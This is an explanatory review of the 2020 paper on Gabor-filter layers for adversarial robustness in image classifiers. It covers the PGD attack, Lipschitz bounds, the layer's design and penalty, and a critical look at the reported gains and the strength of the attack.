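# "Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness" (ECCV 2020): the method, the evidence and the reception

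## Adversarial examples and Gabor filters before December 2019

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a small, deliberate change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make them return the wrong label. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019) reported that networks withstand such changes better when their first layers use Gabor filters. These are small striped patterns that engineers have long used to find edges in images and that neuroscientists use to model cells in the visual cortex. The seven authors, from the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia and the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, released a first draft in December 2019 and presented the work at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV)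 in 2020.

### How small changes fool a classifier

A network receives an image as grids of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), one grid for each colour. A convolutional layer slides a much smaller grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives zero on an evenly lit patch and a large number at a vertical edge with dark on the left and light on the right. A layer holds many filters, each producing its own map of responses, and further layers filter those maps. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

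Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a poor score. The training program uses the gradient to decide which way to adjust each weight. The gradient is how steeply the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. An attacker can keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the image's pixels instead, and change the image to raise the loss.

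In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made small changes to images that caused networks to misclassify them, and named the results adversarial examples. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, networks still classified 51% of the digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

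Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny changes to inputs matter because their effects add up. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, nudging every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn, whereas random nudges mostly cancel out. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with weights averaging 0.1, nudging each input by 0.03, or 3% of its range, shifts the sum by about 9.

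The number ε is the attack strength: the most that any pixel value may change. Researchers often write it in steps of an 8-bit image, so that 8/255 is about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method, spends the whole of ε in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

next image = Π(current image + δ · sign(gradient))

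Here δ is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. A pixel must stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. The table shows two steps on three invented pixels, with ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.02.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Permitted range | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
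| First gradient | 0.8 | −0.003 | −1.2 |
| After the first step | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| After projection | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Second gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| After the second step | 0.54 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| After projection | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the first step moves pixel 2 as far as the others even though its gradient is tiny. The loss now rises in the other direction, so the second step moves pixel 2 back, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make.

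*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual test of robustness. The researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

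### Two measures of robustness

Pérez and colleagues report two figures for each attack. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The flip rate is the share whose predicted class changes, whether or not the first prediction was right. High adversarial accuracy and a low flip rate are both good, but they do not always improve together, as five invented images show. Each cell gives the prediction before and after the attack.

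| True class | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat → cat | dog → dog |
| Dog | dog → cat | dog → cat |
| Ship | ship → truck | truck → truck |
| Frog | frog → bird | bird → bird |
| Deer | deer → deer | deer → deer |

A fall in the flip rate is weak evidence of robustness unless adversarial accuracy rises with it. Network A has a flip rate of 60% and an adversarial accuracy of 40%. Network B has a flip rate of only 20%, but its adversarial accuracy is also 20%. Its flip rate is low because many of its predictions were already wrong before the attack and did not change. A network that predicts "cat" for every image has a flip rate of zero, and Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into predicting a single class like this during training against strong attacks.

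### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues included one-step examples when training an MNIST network and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues instead used PGD to search for the change to each image that raised the loss most, and trained the weights to keep this worst-case loss low. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The method also requires a lot of computation, because it ran a seven-step attack on each training image every time the image was used. A change of architecture that improved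 robustness without this extra computation would be useful.

Even when PGD fails, there may be adversarial examples within ε that the gradient does not lead to. If the loss is so flat around an image that the computed gradient is zero, its sign is zero too and the attack makes no progress. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on it. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random search that finds adversarial examples a gradient attack missed, and attack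 success that does not rise with ε or does not reach 100% once ε is large enough. *Bio-inspired Robustness* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2021), a review of defences modelled on biological vision, added a check with attacks that use no gradients. Against these, a defence that works by masking should do about as well as no defence at all.

### Lipschitz constants and Parseval Networks

Another line of work tried to limit how far any attack could move a network's output. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a layer that only multiplies and adds, the smallest such L is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the most the layer can stretch any change in its input.

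Each layer can further stretch a change in the input. If the first layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the second has a constant of 2, an input change of length d has length at most 3d after the first layer and at most 6d after the second. The same reasoning applies at any depth, so the product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out. ReLU, the usual nonlinear step between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of 1, so it does not change this bound.

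A small enough Lipschitz constant L rules out adversarial examples. According to *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021), the prediction cannot change as long as L times the length of the input change is less than the gap between the top two scores divided by √2. If L is 6 and the gap is 2, no change shorter than about 0.24 can alter the prediction. But an attack that moves all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74. With the same gap, L would have to fall to about 0.8 to guarantee that this attack fails.

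Real networks seldom come near that bound. Sixteen layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 65,536. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that such bounds can be far too pessimistic, because the network may be much less steep near a given image than the worst case allows. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds rule them out. A lower constant in one layer therefore only suggests greater robustness. It lowers the bound if the other layers' constants stay the same, but a later layer's constant can increase and cancel the reduction.

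Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, addressed this by keeping every hidden layer's Lipschitz constant at about 1. After each training update, they apply a second, small update that pushes the weight matrix towards having rows of length 1 at right angles to one another. This moves the matrix's singular values towards 1. Where a network would normally sum the outputs of several layers, theirs takes a weighted average, because a sum could raise the constant again.

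On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the Parseval network reached 96.28% accuracy and an ordinary network 95.63%. Under a moderate attack on CIFAR-100, the Parseval network reached 55.41% and the ordinary one 44.62%. The advantage shrank to 69.10% against 67.21% under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network with adversarial training reached 84.87%. Both robustness tests used the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples at large ε could resist that attack but have no resistance to PGD, so these results don't show how well Parseval Networks resist stronger attacks. Pérez and colleagues still built on the idea, deriving a Lipschitz constant for Gabor filters that training could reduce.

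### Gabor filters, in brains and in networks

A Gabor filter is a cosine wave, drawn as parallel light and dark stripes, that fades from the centre along a bell-shaped curve. It responds strongly to edges and bars that match its stripes in direction and width. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) uses four filters set 45 degrees apart to turn one picture into four, each bringing out the features that run in one direction.

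The link between Gabor filters and biology goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 study of single neurons in the cat's visual cortex. As Pérez and colleagues summarise it, individual cells in the primary visual cortex respond to wave-like textures at different angles. Gabor functions are a standard model of how these "simple cells" respond. Pérez and colleagues reasoned that animals need robust as well as accurate vision to survive, and hypothesised that Gabor filters have "inherent robustness properties" that might carry over to artificial networks.

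This argument is weak. Machiraju and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly how the visual system acquires its robustness, and simple cells are only an early stage of that system. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, also learned many Gabor-like filters in its first layer without being constrained to do so, yet Szegedy and colleagues easily fooled it. Having Gabor-like filters therefore cannot be enough to make a network robust. If restricting the first layers to Gabor filters helps, the reason must be what the restriction excludes or how it changes the rest of the network, and testing this requires an experiment.

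Earlier Gabor networks had aims other than robustness. Sarwar, Panda and Roy (2017), in *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced learned filters with fixed Gabor filters to reduce the number of weights to update, and so the energy and time needed for training. Using fixed filters in the first layer of a small MNIST network saved 20.7% of the training energy and 9.5% of the time, with a 0.62% loss of accuracy. Fixing the second layer as well cut the time by 53% but reduced accuracy by 5.85%, a large loss for such an easy task.

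Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Gabor Convolutional Networks*, kept the learned filters and multiplied each by a set of fixed Gabor filters, producing several oriented versions from one set of weights. Their smallest model had 0.25 million parameters, compared with 3.08 million in an ordinary network, and made slightly fewer errors on MNIST (0.63% against 0.73%). On randomly rotated digits, it roughly halved the error, from 2.82% to 1.45%. Luan and colleagues use "robustness" to mean tolerance of rotation and changes of scale, and the rotations in this test were random rather than chosen to fool the network.

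The closest earlier work is *GaborNet* (2019), in which Alekseev and Bobe adjusted the Gabor parameters, such as the width and direction of the stripes, during training. On a set of cat and dog photographs, their network reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, AlexNet with a Gabor first layer reached 56.01%, compared with 56.68% for the original, so the restriction reduced accuracy only slightly even at scale. Alekseev and Bobe also named robust features as a goal, but they measured only accuracy and speed of learning and did not test the networks against adversarial attacks.

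Pérez and colleagues cite all three projects and write that no previous work on Gabor filters in deep networks had investigated how learnable Gabor filters affect robustness against adversarial attacks.

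## How the Gabor layer and its penalty work

An ordinary convolutional layer learns every weight of every filter separately, so its filters can take any shape. A Gabor layer learns a few numbers instead, and a formula turns them into weights. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Gabor Networks*, an early version of the paper, give the formula as:

G(x, y) = e^(−σ²(x′² + γ²y′²)) · cos(λx′ + ψ)

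x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ and y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

The point (x, y) lies on the filter, with (0, 0) at its centre. The second line rotates that point by θ, so x′ is the distance across the stripes and y′ is the distance along them. The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential makes them fade towards the edges. Another number, α, multiplies the whole filter.

| Symbol | What it controls |
|---|---|
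| σ | How quickly the filter fades away from its centre |
| γ | How quickly it fades along the stripes compared with across them; a small γ gives long stripes |
| λ | How closely packed the stripes are; zero gives no stripes |
| ψ | Where the stripes sit: 0 puts a stripe on the centre, π/2 puts a light–dark boundary there |
| θ | The direction of the stripes |
| α | The strength of the filter; a negative α swaps light and dark |

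Many textbooks use σ for the width of the filter, but here a larger σ makes it narrower. Setting σ = γ = 1, λ = ψ = π/2, θ = 0 and α = −1 on a 3 × 3 grid gives a detector of vertical edges:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| −0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| −0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

### Building the layer

The layer processes its input in four steps.

1. It generates the filters. One set of σ, γ, λ and ψ defines a family, and the layer draws each family at r fixed angles, with a separate α for each. With p families it has rp filters.
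2. It slides every filter over every input channel separately. An input with m channels gives mrp maps of responses.
3. It applies ReLU, so negative responses become zero.
4. It mixes the maps with a 1 × 1 convolution. At each position, this takes the mrp values and forms n weighted sums of them, where n is the number of channels that the next layer expects.

Training adjusts α, σ, γ, λ, ψ and the mixing weights by gradient descent, but the angles stay fixed. Pérez and colleagues' released code uses eight angles by default, 45 degrees apart. When ψ is 0, rotating a filter by 180 degrees leaves its stripes unchanged, so the eight filters in a family have only four distinct shapes.

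In LeNet, a small network for reading digits, replacing the first layer with a Gabor version reduces its parameters from 150 to 120, excluding biases. The ordinary layer has six 5 × 5 filters. The Gabor version has two families, each with four shape parameters and eight values of α, for 24 parameters. Its 1 × 1 convolution, which turns 16 maps into six, adds another 96.

A Gabor layer can also have more weights than the layer it replaces. The first layer of VGG16, a deeper network with 3 × 3 filters, turns three colour channels into 64 maps using 1,728 weights. With three families, the Gabor version produces 72 maps, and the 1 × 1 convolution that mixes them needs 4,608 weights on its own. The Gabor layer does restrict the choice of spatial patterns. All input channels share the same 24 filters, whereas the ordinary layer can learn a different filter for each pair of input and output channels.

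### A bound that falls as the filter narrows

Because a formula generates the filters, Pérez and colleagues could work out how the parameters limit a filter's Lipschitz constant. Their Theorem 1 gives an upper bound for a single filter with α = 1:

L ≤ (1 + a · e^(−σ²m²)) · (1 + b · e^(−σ²γ²n²))

In this formula, a is the number of different non-zero values that x′ takes on the grid, and m is the smallest absolute value among them. b and n are defined the same way for y′.

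The proof starts from the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges, so a filter that leaves on the right comes back on the left. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that convolution then becomes a separate multiplication for each wave frequency. A single filter therefore multiplies each wave by one number, and L is the size of the largest such number.

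Each of these numbers is a sum of the filter's weights, each multiplied by a complex number of length 1. The sum is largest when all the terms point the same way, so it cannot exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values. The cosine's absolute value is at most 1, so dropping it cannot lower the total. The remaining exponential splits into a factor for x′ and a factor for y′. In each factor, the centre contributes 1, and every other position contributes at most as much as the one nearest the centre. Adding these contributions gives the bound.

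On an unrotated 3 × 3 grid, x′ and y′ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, so a and b are 2 and m and n are 1. With γ = 1, the bound is (1 + 2e^(−1))², or 3.01, at σ = 1 and 1.07 at σ = 2. The table compares the bound with the exact constant for several filters, all with ψ = 0.

| Filter | Bound | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, γ = 1, λ = 0 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| σ = 1, γ = 1, λ = π/2 | 3.01 | 1.74 |
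| σ = 1, γ = 1, λ = 0, rotated 45° | 11.7 | 3.01 |
| σ = 2, γ = 1, λ = 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| σ = 2, γ = 0, λ = 0 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| σ = 2, γ = 1, λ = 0, α = 3 | 1.07, without α | 3.22 |

The bound is exact for some filters and loose for others. At λ = π/2, the cosine is zero in the left and right columns, which removes six of the nine weights, but the bound stays the same because it does not contain λ. Rotation loosens the bound further. At 45 degrees, x′ takes five values instead of three, and the formula counts every combination of x′ and y′, including those where the filter has no pixel. The filter in that row is round, so rotating it does not change its real effect.

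The assumption about wrapping matters less for the bound than for measurements. With zero padding, the common alternative, a filter's constant still cannot exceed the sum of its absolute weights. But Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, found that methods that assume wrapping can give singular values with large errors under other kinds of padding, especially in layers with many channels.

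### Two penalties and the parameters they leave free

Since the bound falls as σ rises, Pérez and colleagues changed the training loss so that a larger σ lowers it. The simpler version is:

loss = classification loss − βσ²

The constant β sets how much σ counts. This penalty has no floor: raising σ from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 3β, and raising it from 2 to 3 lowers it by another 5β. If narrow filters classify well enough, σ can grow forever. The alternative uses tanh, a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1:

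loss = classification loss − β(μ tanh σ)²

Here μ is a scaling constant. Increasing σ from 1 to 2 now lowers the loss by 0.35βμ², but increasing it from 2 to 3 lowers the loss by only 0.06βμ², so there is soon little to gain from a larger σ. Both versions take almost no computation, unlike adversarial training.

Neither version guarantees a small constant. Brau and colleagues point out that penalties in general compete with the classification loss, so training may settle short of the target. The Gabor penalty also acts on only one of the numbers that determine the layer's constant. As the last two rows of the table show, setting γ = 0 or α = 3 brings the constant of a filter with σ = 2 back above 3. The 1 × 1 weights can also raise the layer's constant, since doubling all of them doubles it. Pérez and colleagues trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which discourages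 this kind of compensation but does not rule it out.

A layer with many filters also stretches its input more than any single filter does. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that when several filters share one input channel, their squared effects add up at each frequency. Sixteen filters that each pass the image through unchanged therefore have a joint constant of √16, or 4, before the mixing step, although the theorem would give each one a bound close to 1.

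Even lowering the constant L for the whole network does not necessarily make it more robust. *LiST* (2026), a training method for networks with limited Lipschitz constants, uses the fact that dividing all the class scores by a number divides L by the same number. This changes no prediction, with or without an attack, because the gaps between the scores shrink by the same factor. The penalty can help only if it reduces L by a larger factor than it reduces those gaps.

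Raising σ also changes what the filter can detect. In the round 3 × 3 filter, the weights directly beside the centre are 37% of the central weight at σ = 1 and 2% at σ = 2. As σ grows further, the filter becomes a single point that multiplies each pixel by a constant and no longer compares it with its neighbours. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is smallest for this shape, known as a Dirac delta.

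### What the trained filters looked like

Pérez and colleagues measured the singular values of the replaced layers in LeNet, AlexNet and VGG16. In most cases the Gabor layers had smaller singular values than the standard layers, often clustered between 0 and 0.5, and a smaller maximum, which is the layer's Lipschitz constant. The penalty usually lowered the maximum further. In LeNet, Gabor filters alone brought most of the singular values closer together but did not reduce the largest. Adding the penalty reduced it sharply.

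The paper's supplement describes these as singular values of the filters, which would leave out any stretching by the 1 × 1 weights that mix the filter outputs. An ordinary layer has no separate mixing step, so its singular values omit nothing comparable, and the comparison may favour the Gabor layers.

Pictures of LeNet's filters show how its Lipschitz constant fell. The filters in one family already looked much like single points without the penalty, and with it every filter in the layer became a point. A point looks the same in all eight rotations, so the 16 filters differed only in strength. If the pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the layer has no biases (the default in the released code), each of the layer's six outputs is the input image multiplied by a fixed number. LeNet could still read digits because a later convolutional layer compares neighbouring pixels.

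The penalty produced its largest gains in accuracy under attack on LeNet, where the filters could no longer detect edges or bars. Those gains did not come from a resemblance to the visual cortex, so they are hard to reconcile with the biological explanation for the filters' robustness.

AlexNet's filters kept their Gabor shapes, including blobs, bars and edges at various angles, and the penalty barely changed them. The grid may be part of the reason, because positions in the released code always run from −1 to 1, whatever the size of the filter. The pixels of an 11 × 11 filter, the size in the original AlexNet, are therefore only 0.2 apart, and at σ = 2 the weights beside the centre of a round filter are still 85% of the central weight. AlexNet's filters would collapse only at a much larger σ than LeNet's, which are 5 × 5. The biological explanation remains possible for networks like AlexNet,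 but the penalty's effect on LeNet does not support it.

Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in an MNIST network made robust by adversarial training. The network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. However, that network added a bias after the filter, so the output for a pixel x was ReLU(αx − β), where β is now a threshold. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dark pixel at 0.1 gives zero, even after an attack raises it by 0.3. Such a filter removes small changes to dark pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. A point filter without a bias passes the change on, multiplied by α.

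Mądry and colleagues also tried building their robust network's features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Point filters may be part of what a robust digit classifier learns, but they do not make a network robust by themselves.

### Doubts about small norms as a route to robustness

The penalty is based on the general assumption that a network is harder to attack when its layers have smaller Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant used here is one of the norms that measure how much a layer can stretch its input. Liang and Huang (2021) disputed the assumption with proofs and experiments in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*.

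They first prove that a network's layers can have arbitrarily large norms while the network's Lipschitz constant is zero. For example, multiplying a number by 1,000, applying ReLU, multiplying by −1,000 and applying ReLU again always gives zero, although each layer has a norm of 1,000. They also prove that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large constant, provided that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. The network can be steep between the classes and flat around the images, and an attacker limited to ε can reach only the flat regions.

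These proofs show what is possible, but trained networks might behave differently. Liang and Huang therefore trained each of four networks on CIFAR-10 with four ways of reducing norms, each at four strengths. They tested them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks published in 2020. The networks classified almost no images correctly under attacks of size 4/255 and 8/255, so they compared the networks at 1/255. At its strongest setting, every method left every network less robust than ordinary training did. ResNet-18's accuracy under attack fell from 37.0% to between 20.0% and 35.2%. Milder settings sometimes helped, and the best of them raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 43.2%.

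Liang and Huang also measured networks after adversarial training. These networks resisted attacks far better than ordinary ones, but their layers had similar or larger norms. A network from earlier work that limited every convolutional layer's norm to at most 1 reached only 8.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, when the best defences reached about 59.5%.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report more favourable results, which suggest that reducing norms so often disappoints partly because other layers compensate. They capped the constant of every convolutional and fully connected layer in a ResNet-18 at 1, but accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 rose only from 22.2% to 24.5%. The network also contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel. In a smaller network, the constant of batch normalisation grew as they tightened the cap on the convolution before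 it. When they removed batch normalisation from the capped ResNet-18, accuracy under attack rose to 41.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.3% to 92.1%. They did not test these networks with AutoAttack, so the gain might shrink under stronger attacks. The Gabor penalty acts on at most three layers, so all the others can still compensate.

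## The experiments, from first draft to conference paper

Pérez and colleagues posted *Robust Gabor Networks* on 11 December 2019. On 27 March 2020 they replaced it with a longer revision titled *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*. The revision added adversarial training, a third network on CIFAR-100, and tables showing how the number of families, p, affects the results. It also moved the ImageNet results to the supplement and dropped the first draft's strongest attacks (ε = 0.1 on colour images and ε = 0.4 on MNIST).

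The conference paper's abstract differs little from the revision's. In both, Pérez and colleagues claim a "consistent boost in robustness" and "large" gains, but in the later one they no longer mention that Gabor layers add a negligible number of parameters. They also added three references for the conference, including Szegedy and colleagues' paper introducing adversarial examples.

### Networks, images and attack

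The revision's experiments covered four architectures and four main datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | Datasets | Layers replaced | Families (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | First | 2 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | First | 7 |
| WideResNet | SVHN, CIFAR-100 | First | 4 on SVHN, 3 on CIFAR-100 |
| VGG16 | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | First three | 3, 1 and 3 |

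The standard and Gabor networks had the same training schedule on every dataset except ImageNet, which was too large. Pérez and colleagues explained in the first draft that for ImageNet they took a VGG16 already trained on that dataset, inserted Gabor layers and trained only those layers for 15 epochs. The rest of the network kept the weights it had learned with ordinary filters.

The attack was PGD with 200 steps, run from ten random starting points around each image. Mądry and colleagues had used 20 steps for the CIFAR-10 result of 45.8%. The attack strengths were 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255 on colour images and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST. The released code, *Gabor Layers for Robustness*, attacks the saved version of each network that had the best validation accuracy.

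Without an attack, Gabor layers reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest loss on the four main datasets was on CIFAR-100, where VGG16 fell from 67.54% to 64.49%. No other network lost more than 1.33 points, and WideResNet on SVHN gained 0.08 points. According to the first draft, the penalty reduced accuracy by at most another 0.34 points.

### Results under attack

Each cell of the table gives adversarial accuracy in percent at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, in that order.

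| Dataset and network | Standard | Gabor | Regularised Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, WideResNet | 40.27 / 1.02 / 1.32 | 49.35 / 1.03 / 1.36 | 53.36 / 1.13 / 1.19 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 57.86 / 5.84 / 2.33 | 62.88 / 14.57 / 7.98 | 64.03 / 15.99 / 8.88 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.22 / 23.63 / 13.88 | 37.60 / 30.11 / 19.50 | 38.07 / 30.69 / 19.93 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 15.05 / 4.80 / 5.37 | 14.77 / 7.71 / 6.25 | 14.68 / 7.88 / 6.67 |
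| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 4.52 / 2.38 / 1.65 | 8.06 / 2.92 / 2.40 | 9.33 / 3.07 / 2.59 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 27.22 / 18.46 / 10.49 | 31.12 / 25.82 / 15.40 | 31.68 / 26.64 / 16.06 |

Gabor layers alone raised adversarial accuracy in 17 of these 18 comparisons, although two of the gains, both for WideResNet on SVHN, were only 0.01 and 0.04 points. At 8/255, VGG16's accuracy rose from 23.63% to 30.11% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.84% to 14.57% on SVHN. The penalty added 4.01 points to WideResNet's accuracy on SVHN at 2/255, but changed every other result in the table by less than 1.5 points.

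The exception is AlexNet at 2/255, where accuracy fell from 15.05% to 14.77%. Pérez and colleagues tried eight values of p for AlexNet, and every one did worse than the standard network at 2/255 and better at 8/255. The flip rate at 2/255 still improved from 56.88% to 49.73%, so the Gabor network's predictions changed less often but were not correct more often.

On ImageNet, Gabor layers lowered VGG16's adversarial accuracy from 2.95% to 2.24% at 8/255 and from 3.33% to 3.15% at 16/255. The flip rate improved slightly, from 95.07% to 94.46% and from 97.37% to 96.68% respectively. In the first draft, the authors acknowledged that accuracy under attack had not increased. In the revision, they reported "similar gains in robustness in terms of flip rates", which are weak evidence when accuracy falls. But training only the Gabor layers may have put them at a disadvantage, and both networks' accuracy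 was so close to zero that the experiment provides little evidence for or against Gabor layers on large datasets.

### Where the "almost 18%" came from

In the introduction to the revision, Pérez and colleagues write that they improved the robustness of certain networks by "almost 18%" at 8/255. But the largest gain in their results at 8/255 is 10.15 points, for VGG16 on SVHN with Gabor layers and the penalty together.

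The figure does roughly match LeNet on MNIST at ε = 0.2. The standard network scored 4.39%, the Gabor network 7.94% and the regularised one 22.69%, a total gain of 18.3 points. The mix-up probably dates from the first draft, which put all the datasets in one table. The MNIST result for 0.2 was in the row labelled 8/255, with the true attack strengths given in a note. The revision has a separate, correctly labelled table for MNIST, but its text still describes two of the MNIST attacks as 2/255 and 8/255.

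The headline figure was measured on a much easier dataset at an attack strength of 0.2, or 51/255, which is more than six times 8/255. It comes from the network whose filters had collapsed to points. The gain also depends heavily on the attack strength. At ε = 0.1 the three networks scored 80.04%, 80.58% and 88.42%, and at 0.3 all scored below 1%.

### Adding adversarial training

For the revision, Pérez and colleagues also trained AlexNet and VGG16 on adversarial examples with ε = 8/255. They used "free" adversarial training, which saves time by computing the gradients for the weights and the attack together. It trains on each batch of images several times in a row, here eight, so that the attack can build up. The table gives these networks' adversarial accuracy at 8/255.

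| Adversarially trained network | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.24 | 41.95 | 13.48 | 18.49 |
| Gabor | 20.26 | 42.41 | 10.94 | 19.66 |
| Regularised Gabor | 22.15 | 44.02 | 13.62 | 19.41 |

The regularised Gabor network beat the standard one in all four cases, by 0.14 to 2.91 points. Gabor layers alone helped in three cases, by at most 1.17 points, and lowered AlexNet's score on CIFAR-100 by 2.54 points. The authors conclude that Gabor layers and adversarial training work well together, which is fair for the regularised networks but too strong for Gabor layers alone.

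Adversarial training also shrank the advantage of Gabor layers. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the layers added 6.48 points without adversarial training and 0.46 with it. Adversarial training may already provide most of the benefit of Gabor layers, or the attack may have made the networks trained without adversarial training look more robust than they were.

### Was the attack strong enough?

The standard VGG16 had no defence, yet it classified 23.63% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD at 8/255, which is suspiciously high. Liang and Huang found that ordinary networks got almost no CIFAR-10 images right under AutoAttack, even at 4/255. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and one is a random search that uses no gradients. The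 standard VGG16 would probably score close to zero under AutoAttack, which would mean that most of its 23.63% reflects adversarial examples that PGD missed.

The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) lists attacking a similar undefended network among the basic checks that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019. If an attack leaves many of that network's predictions intact, it cannot be trusted to measure a defence. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, by Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), provides a rough comparison. Their single-step attack at 4/255 reduced an undefended VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23.26%. Pérez and colleagues' attack left their standard VGG16 with about the same accuracy, despite using 200 steps and twice the strength.

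A network can also score well under a one-step attack and still be vulnerable. When Benz and colleagues added batch normalisation to VGG16, its accuracy under this attack rose to 51.28%, although their main finding is that batch normalisation makes networks more vulnerable. They explain that a one-step attack works best when the loss rises in a nearly straight line, and that batch normalisation makes the rise less straight.

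The CIFAR-100 results raise the same doubt. At 8/255, the Gabor VGG16 scored 25.82% without adversarial training and 19.66% with it. Training against attacks of this strength should not make a network less able to resist them. Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training held up under their attacks, so the lower score is probably the more reliable one. Alternatively, the adversarial training may have gone badly on CIFAR-100. Pérez and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on unaltered images, which would help to check this.

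If a network is so confident that rounding makes the gradient zero, the attack's 200 steps achieve nothing, and its ten restarts help only if one of them starts at a point with a usable gradient. The attack's strength also depends on its step size, which Pérez and colleagues do not state.

#### Accuracies that rise with attack strength

Another warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list is an attack that does not succeed more often when ε increases. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the standard AlexNet's accuracy rose from 4.80% to 5.37%. Accuracy also rose slightly for all three WideResNets on SVHN and for both networks on ImageNet. A perfect attack could not produce this rise, because every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. In the first draft, the authors remarked on the rise on ImageNet and suggested that the attack was simply very strong. They left the remark out of the revision.

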